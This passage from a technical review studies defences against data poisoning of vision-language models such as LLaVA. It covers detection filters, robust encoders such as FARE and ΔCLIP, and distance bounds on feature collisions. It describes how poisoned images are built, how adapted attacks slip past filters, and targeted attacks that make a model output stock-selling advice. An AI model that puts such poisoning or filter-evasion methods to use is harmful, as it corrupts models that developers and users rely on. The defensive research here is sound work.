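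Attackers who know how TraceGuard works had mixed success. For MP-Nav, altering the pictures to evade the filter let a quarter of the poisons through, but cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 94.3% to 3.9%. Li and colleagues had predicted such a trade-off, because the filter looks for relationships that they expect an attack to need. But one adapted version of an attack on image retrieval got 87% of its poisons past the filter and was no weaker than the original. After filtering, it succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original.

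### Density filters against DPOison-VL

Jian and Yang also tried to filter out their own poisons, using the pictures of cars and traffic lights. They tested three filters of the same family as Detect-CLIP, each with two CLIP encoders. The best combination, SLOF with the larger encoder, caught 4.9% of the poisons when it flagged 5% of the data, about as many as random selection would catch. When it flagged 10%, it caught 12.9%. A filter based only on the distance to the k-th neighbour caught none when it flagged 5%. The poisons for each task all show the same kind of object, so they probably have many close neighbours and look less isolated than ordinary training pictures.

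Comparing Detect-CLIP's 50% on Shadowcast with SLOF's 4.9% here does not show which attack is easier to detect, because the clean data and the details of the filters also differed. Jian and Yang conclude that existing filters do not protect preference training reliably. Their evidence covers only filters that look for isolated pictures, and they did not compare neighbours by picture with neighbours by text.

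Such a comparison may not work as well against DPOison-VL. Its pixel changes steer the training update without having to move a picture's features to another concept, so the features of a blue car photograph could stay close to those of other blue cars. Preference data also pair each picture with two answers, one naming each colour, so a filter would need a rule for which answer to treat as the caption.

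## FARE and later robust encoders: can the vision encoder refuse the collision?

The filters in the TraceGuard comparison look for poisons without changing the model. A developer could instead keep the poisoned data and replace the vision encoder with one whose features barely change when the pixels change slightly. An altered photograph of Biden would then have roughly the same features as an ordinary one, so its truthful caption would do little harm.

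Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) built such a replacement for CLIP in *Robust CLIP*, using a method they call FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). They wanted to protect people from altered images at the time of use and did not test FARE on poisoned training data. But both kinds of attack need an encoder whose features shift a lot after a faint change to an image, and FARE is designed to remove that weakness.

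### How FARE retrains CLIP

FARE starts from OpenAI's CLIP and keeps a frozen copy for reference. For each training photograph x, the software searches for an altered version z whose features lie as far as possible from the frozen copy's features for x. It then adjusts the encoder to bring the two closer together. With φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for the frozen copy, the loss is

L(x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

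FARE's search uses projected gradient descent to push a photograph's features away from where they started, whereas a Shadowcast attacker uses it to pull them towards those of another photograph. If even the worst perturbation moves the features only slightly, they can't move far towards those of a photograph of Trump or any other image.

The unaltered photograph is one of the permitted versions, so a low loss also keeps the features of ordinary images close to CLIP's. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a trained LLaVA without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the match between an image and a text, measured by the cosine similarity of their features, changes by at most 2d/‖φ₀(x)‖, where d is the distance the image's features have moved. If the original image features have length 10 and move by 0.5, the match changes by at most 0.1.

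The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet without its labels and used about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP. The team made one version with changes of up to 2/255 and another with up to 4/255, called FARE-2 and FARE-4 here.

An earlier method, TeCoA, does use the labels. It turns the name of each ImageNet class into a short text, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the encoder to match the altered photograph with the right text. With ψ for CLIP's text encoder, tₖ for the text of class k and y for the true class, its loss is

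−log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ).

Schlarmann and colleagues object that this loss covers only the classes in ImageNet, so training can distort the features of everything else. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector, which LLaVA uses. A further problem for collisions is that ImageNet's class names don't distinguish one politician from another, so Biden's features could move close to Trump's with little effect on the loss.

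Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured how far the image alterations used in each method's training shift the encoder's features. The average cosine similarity between the original and altered images' features was 0.597 for TeCoA and 0.271 for FARE. FARE therefore prepares the encoder for much larger feature shifts, which a collision requires.

### How close a poison can get

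Suppose that no permitted change moves an image's features by more than r. Let b be the base photograph of Biden, t the target photograph of Trump, and D the distance between their features. A poison p made from b lies within r of b. The direct route from b to t cannot be longer than the route through p, so

‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖ ≥ ‖φ(b) − φ(t)‖ − ‖φ(p) − φ(b)‖ ≥ D − r.

If D is 10 and r is 12, as it might be with an ordinary encoder, the formula rules nothing out. With a robust encoder for which r is 3, the poison stays at least 7 from the photograph of Trump and at most 3 from the original photograph of Biden, so training on it would teach the model much the same thing as training on the original. The poison stays closer to its base than to its target whenever r is less than half of D.

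FARE's loss gives an upper bound on r. If the worst loss for b is s², all permitted versions of b have features within s of φ₀(b). The features of any two versions, including the poison and the unaltered photograph, are therefore at most 2s apart, so r is at most 2s.

The limit also affects gradient attacks such as DPOison-VL, which do not aim for a collision. When the encoder is frozen, the image affects the language model only through its features. If those features can move by at most r, the attacker has fewer ways to steer the update. The formula doesn't show how much this restricts the attacker, because a small shift in the features might still have a strong effect on the language model.

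All this depends on r, and training encourages a small r but doesn't guarantee one. FARE lowers the average loss over ImageNet photographs, so the loss could still be high for some photographs of Biden. During training, it searches for the worst alteration in only ten steps and can miss it. Tests can miss it too. In attacks on LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues found that a 500-step search succeeded much less often than a 10,000-step one, so a quick test can make an encoder look safer than it is.

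The loss also applies to the single vector that CLIP compares with a text, whereas LLaVA-1.5 reads 576 vectors for each image. Tests on LLaVA show that robustness in the single vector carries over to some extent, but the formula would have to hold for the vectors LLaVA reads.

Another gap is that Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE for changes of 2 or 4 steps, while Shadowcast permits 8. An attacker can reach 8 steps with two changes of 4, so if r were 3 for every possible image, the total shift could be at most 6. In the example, the poison could then come within 4 of Trump while lying 6 from Biden, and the advantage would be gone. Even the limit of 6 is uncertain, because FARE's training covers changes to ordinary photographs, and the second change starts from a picture that is no longer an ordinary photograph.

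D matters as much as r, and it is small for things that look alike. Robust training may make it even smaller. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE-4 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 77.9% to 63.8% on car models and from 79.2% to 58.1% on kinds of flower, but only from 99.3% to 96.0% on a set of ten broad classes. An encoder that is worse at fine distinctions could also bring the features of Trump and Biden, two elderly men in suits, closer together, though nobody seems to have measured this.

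### What FARE costs LLaVA-1.5

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on two captioning tasks and two sets of questions about pictures. The figures below average the four scores. They mix percentages of correct answers with CIDEr, a captioning score that can exceed 100, so they are useful for comparing encoders but are not percentages.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Unaltered images | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
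|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE-4 lowers performance on ordinary images by about 11 points. Accuracy on questions that require reading text in a picture falls from 37.1% to 27.6%. The score on POPE, which tests whether the model reports objects that aren't in the picture, falls from 84.5 to 76.3.

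The score of 26.3 under attack is far above 1.0 but far below 65.0. Those attacks only had to make the answers worse in some way. An attacker making a collision has a specific goal, so a collision is more like the targeted attacks in the same study, which tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With changes of up to 4/255, the targeted attacks succeeded in all 150 attempts against CLIP, 2.0% of attempts against FARE-2 and none against FARE-4.

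Two later studies disagree about FARE-4 at Shadowcast's budget of 8/255. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.7% of targeted attacks succeeded, or one in 60. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that such attacks became largely successful again. Malik and colleagues searched for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000 and retrained FARE for larger images, and either difference might explain the gap. The 1.7% figure understates the attacks' effect because it counts only exact copies of the attacker's sentence. Caption quality in the same test fell from 80.4 at 4/255 to 57.9 at 8/255, so the altered images were also misleading the model in other ways.

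### Robust training from the beginning

Wang and colleagues argue that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet is not enough. They trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on altered images from the start, using about a billion captioned web images. They altered the images in each batch to match the wrong captions and trained the encoder to match them with the right ones. The changes went up to 4/255 for most of the training and 8/255 in the last stage, so ΔCLIP is one of the few encoders whose training covered Shadowcast's budget.

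They then tuned LLaVA on top of it in two ways. One was ordinary instruction tuning. The other also altered the tuning images to make the model predict the wrong next word, and trained the model to predict the right one. The averages below come from the same four tasks as before, but with a different random selection of images.

| Model | Unaltered images | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
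|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 77.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE-4 | 65.5 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 79.4 | 62.9 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP, tuning on images altered by up to 8/255 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 50.3 |

With ordinary tuning, ΔCLIP seems to offer robustness without a lower score on unaltered images. But it is a larger network than the CLIP encoder in the first row and was trained on different data, which may account for part of its high score. Training it took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, so few developers could train their own, though they could use a published one.

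Malik and colleagues removed the difference in size by training LLaVA with a robust encoder as large as CLIP's, which another team had also trained on altered web images and their captions. Under the strongest attack Malik's team used at 8/255, the new model's average captioning score was 41.6, compared with 13.0 for FARE-4 and 1.1 for CLIP. On unaltered images, it scored 96.1, compared with 87.6 for FARE-4 and 100.3 for CLIP.

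Malik and colleagues blame FARE's weaker result on its loss, which ties the new encoder to CLIP's original features and so limits how robust it can become. This is plausible because CLIP's features partly depend on faint patterns that a robust encoder should ignore. But the better encoder was also trained on far more data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Dropping the tie to CLIP is not enough by itself, since a smaller encoder trained on altered ImageNet photographs with no such tie scored only 7.3 under the same attack.

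In the same study, Malik and colleagues came closest to measuring r inside a vision-language model. They compared the features of ordinary and altered images after the connector had converted them. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 with their most robust model. If each feature vector is scaled to length 1, a similarity of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), which gives 0.97 for CLIP and 0.32 for the robust model.

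Suppose photographs of Trump and Biden had a similarity of 0.7, which corresponds to a distance of 0.77. With r = 0.32, the robust model would keep a poison at least 0.45 from its target, while CLIP's figure would not guarantee any separation. The 0.7 is invented for illustration. The real r must also be larger than 0.32, because that figure is an average and the attacks were designed to cause wrong answers rather than to shift the features as far as possible.

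Tuning on altered images with the ordinary CLIP encoder ruined the model in both studies. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, its average captioning score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores under the strongest attack were zero. With a robust encoder, such tuning helped against strong attacks in both studies. Wang and colleagues let the encoder change slowly during this tuning, but Malik and colleagues got better results by freezing it. Letting it change lowered their captioning score under the strongest attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Developers who adopt a robust encoder therefore have some reason to freeze it, but a collision is easiest to plan when the encoder is frozen and its weights are public.

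Other teams have tried to improve the cheap fine-tuning method:

- Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, train the encoder inside a small vision-language model to prefer the description of a clean image over the one that an altered image produces. Malik and colleagues found it better than FARE-4 but similarly limited under strong attacks.
- Waseda and colleagues use detailed captions in place of class names. On average over 16 collections of images, their encoder classified unaltered pictures slightly better than FARE (51.6% against 50.3%).
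- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, keep a loss like FARE's and add a second one that holds the altered image close to its caption and away from the most similar wrong caption.
- *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also uses richer text, to create training images that remain misleading when the wording changes slightly.

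Captions help mainly against attacks meant to break the match between an image and a text. A collision is made to match another image's features, so the part of the loss that FARE introduced is still the most relevant.

### Why the changes become visible

An encoder might have a feature that compares the average brightness of a picture's left and right halves. Fine speckle barely affects this feature, because the light and dark dots cancel out. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 steps can shift the comparison by at most 16, by brightening one whole half by 8 and darkening the other by 8. This leaves a faint edge down the middle. To match a target photograph whose comparison differs by 60, the attacker would need changes of 30 steps, and anyone could see the edge.

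Robust encoders use much more complicated features, but the attacker has the same problem. Training has weakened the encoder's response to patterns that small changes can add or remove (the non-robust features of the 2019 experiments). The encoder now responds mostly to larger shapes, outlines and areas of colour, which people also see, so an attacker has to alter those. This agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes made with a robust network could make people report the wrong animal.

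Wang, Xie and colleagues published examples of the effect on LLaVA, using photographs altered to make the model output a sentence about selling stocks. At the same limit on pixel changes, the alterations were easier to see when they attacked a robust model than when they attacked one with ordinary CLIP. With a limit of 16/255 and their own most robust models, the altered pictures seemed to show parts of the sentence as writing, although the search followed only the gradient and was not designed to draw letters. The evidence is a handful of pictures that the researchers judged themselves, without a test on viewers.

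A poison that collided with Trump in such an encoder would presumably contain traces of Trump's face or hair, much like the overlay in Poison Frogs. A cap of 8/255 would keep those traces faint, probably too faint to complete the match. Raising the cap would make them easier for a suspicious reviewer to spot. A reviewer who checks only that the caption fits the picture might still approve it, because the picture would still show Biden, even with a faint second face.

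### Poisoning models that have robust training

Direct tests of robust training against poisons have used image classifiers. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested ordinary adversarial training and their own variant. The variant splits each batch of training images in two, treats one part as pretend targets, alters the other part into poisons aimed at those targets, and trains the network to classify both parts correctly.

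The test below used Bullseye Polytope, the collision attack that puts the target in the middle of the poisons. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, and then only its last layer was retrained on the poisoned data. Poisons made up 1% of the images and had pixel changes of up to 16 steps, twice Shadowcast's limit.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
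| Random noise added to the images | 90% | 90.5% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% |
| Spectral signatures, a filter for unusual features | 0% | 92.1% |
| Adversarial training, up to 8 steps | 5% | 77.8% |
| Adversarial training, up to 16 steps | 5% | 59.0% |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single success and the differences between the last three rows mean little, but the drop from 100% is clear. At least the last row is also a fair test against an informed attacker, because Geiping and colleagues made the poisons with the defended network itself. The original Poison Frogs attack's success rate fell from 100% to 15% under the same defence.

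Adversarial training with changes of 8 steps worked against poisons with changes of 16. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that poisons weaken even when the training uses smaller changes than the poisons do. Those poisons aimed to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, but the result makes FARE-4's smaller budget look like a less serious problem than the doubled r suggested.

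Geiping and colleagues also tested a setup closer to that of a developer who downloads a robust encoder. They trained the network on simulated poisons, froze all but the last layer, and then retrained that layer on the real poisons with no defence. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, so most of the protection was already in the frozen features.

Their pictures of the feature space suggest two reasons. First, few poisons ended up near the target, as the distance bound would suggest. Second, the network tended to give those that did come close the target's class, despite their labels. It treated them as mislabelled examples, so the false association never formed. A language model has far more adjustable weights than the last layer of a classifier, so it could perhaps fit such examples more easily. For the attack to work, however, the model would also have to apply the wrong name to ordinary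 photographs of the target.

The filter in the table did better than any of the robust networks and did not reduce accuracy. But Geiping and colleagues set the filters to look for the exact number of poisons, which a real developer would not know. Random noise hardly helped in the poisoning test, even though Malik and colleagues found that adding noise to an altered image at the time of use raised the similarity between its CLIP features and those of the original from 0.53 to 0.71.

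Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed poisons specifically for robust training in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* On CIFAR-10, these poisons did substantial harm even though the training covered changes as large as the poisons contained, which many had assumed would be enough protection. With both the poisons and the training limited to changes of 8/255, the poisons cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 13.31%, as much as throwing away 83% of the training data.

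*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of an attack. One pushes each image's features away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls them towards the centre of the nearest other class. The second resembles a feature collision, except that the target is a whole class rather than one image. It probably succeeds because it chooses the nearest class, for which D is smallest. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports that its poisons also disrupted adversarial training, even when the attacker's network was trained by a different method from the victim's.

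Wen and colleagues' main result is about lowering a classifier's accuracy across the board, so it does not show that 50 altered photographs could make a model confuse two people. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) come closer to showing this in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*. They designed correctly labelled poisons that control an adversarially trained classifier's answer for one chosen image while altering only a small part of the training data. So the low success rates in the table hold for the attacks Geiping and colleagues tried, and a better attack might succeed more often.

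### The missing test on a vision-language model

Nobody appears to have published a test of FARE, ΔCLIP or any other robust encoder against Shadowcast or a similar attack. Xu and colleagues left defences to later work. They expected adversarial training to be hard to adapt to vision-language models because it needs a lot of computation, relies on particular losses and designs, and would probably reduce performance. Developers can now avoid much of the first two problems by downloading a robust encoder and tuning the rest of the model in the usual way.

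The experiment would need little that doesn't already exist. A team could take the photographs, captions and 3,500 clean descriptions that Xu and colleagues used, and tune LLaVA-1.5 with three frozen encoders in turn: CLIP, FARE-4 and one trained on altered web images. For each encoder it would tune a separate model on each of these sets:

- The clean descriptions alone. A robust encoder may lose the detail that distinguishes Trump from Biden, and a model that confuses them without any poison would make the attack look successful.
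- The clean descriptions plus the poison captions with unaltered photographs. This would show how much the text does by itself.
- The clean descriptions plus poisons made for ordinary CLIP, to represent an attacker who doesn't know about the change of encoder.
- The clean descriptions plus poisons made for the encoder actually in use.
- The clean descriptions plus real photographs of Trump with captions that name Biden. If the model did not learn the false name even from these, a failed collision would reveal nothing about the encoder.

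An attacker who doesn't know that FARE-4 has replaced ordinary CLIP would probably fail. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to mislead LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, then gave the same images to LLaVA with FARE-4. The captioning score was 3.1 with CLIP and 105.3 with FARE-4, the latter about the same as for unaltered images. FARE-4 should likewise map a Shadowcast poison to features close to those of the original photograph.

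The test should assume an attacker who knows the encoder, because FARE's weights are as public as CLIP's. For each poison this attacker makes, the team should report its distance from its base and from its target in all the features that the language model receives. If the poisons stayed near their bases and the attack failed, the distance bound would explain why. If they stayed near and the attack still worked, the language model would have learned from a small shift, and a robust encoder would offer less protection than the distances suggest. The search for each poison would have to be thorough, because in earlier tests weak searches made defences look much stronger than they were.

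The team should run all this at 4, 8 and 16 steps and show the poisons to annotators who don't expect them, since people might catch an attack that needs 16 steps. They should also test the check-engine and low-fuel lights as well as the two presidents, and measure D for both pairs, because the bound gives the least protection where D is small.
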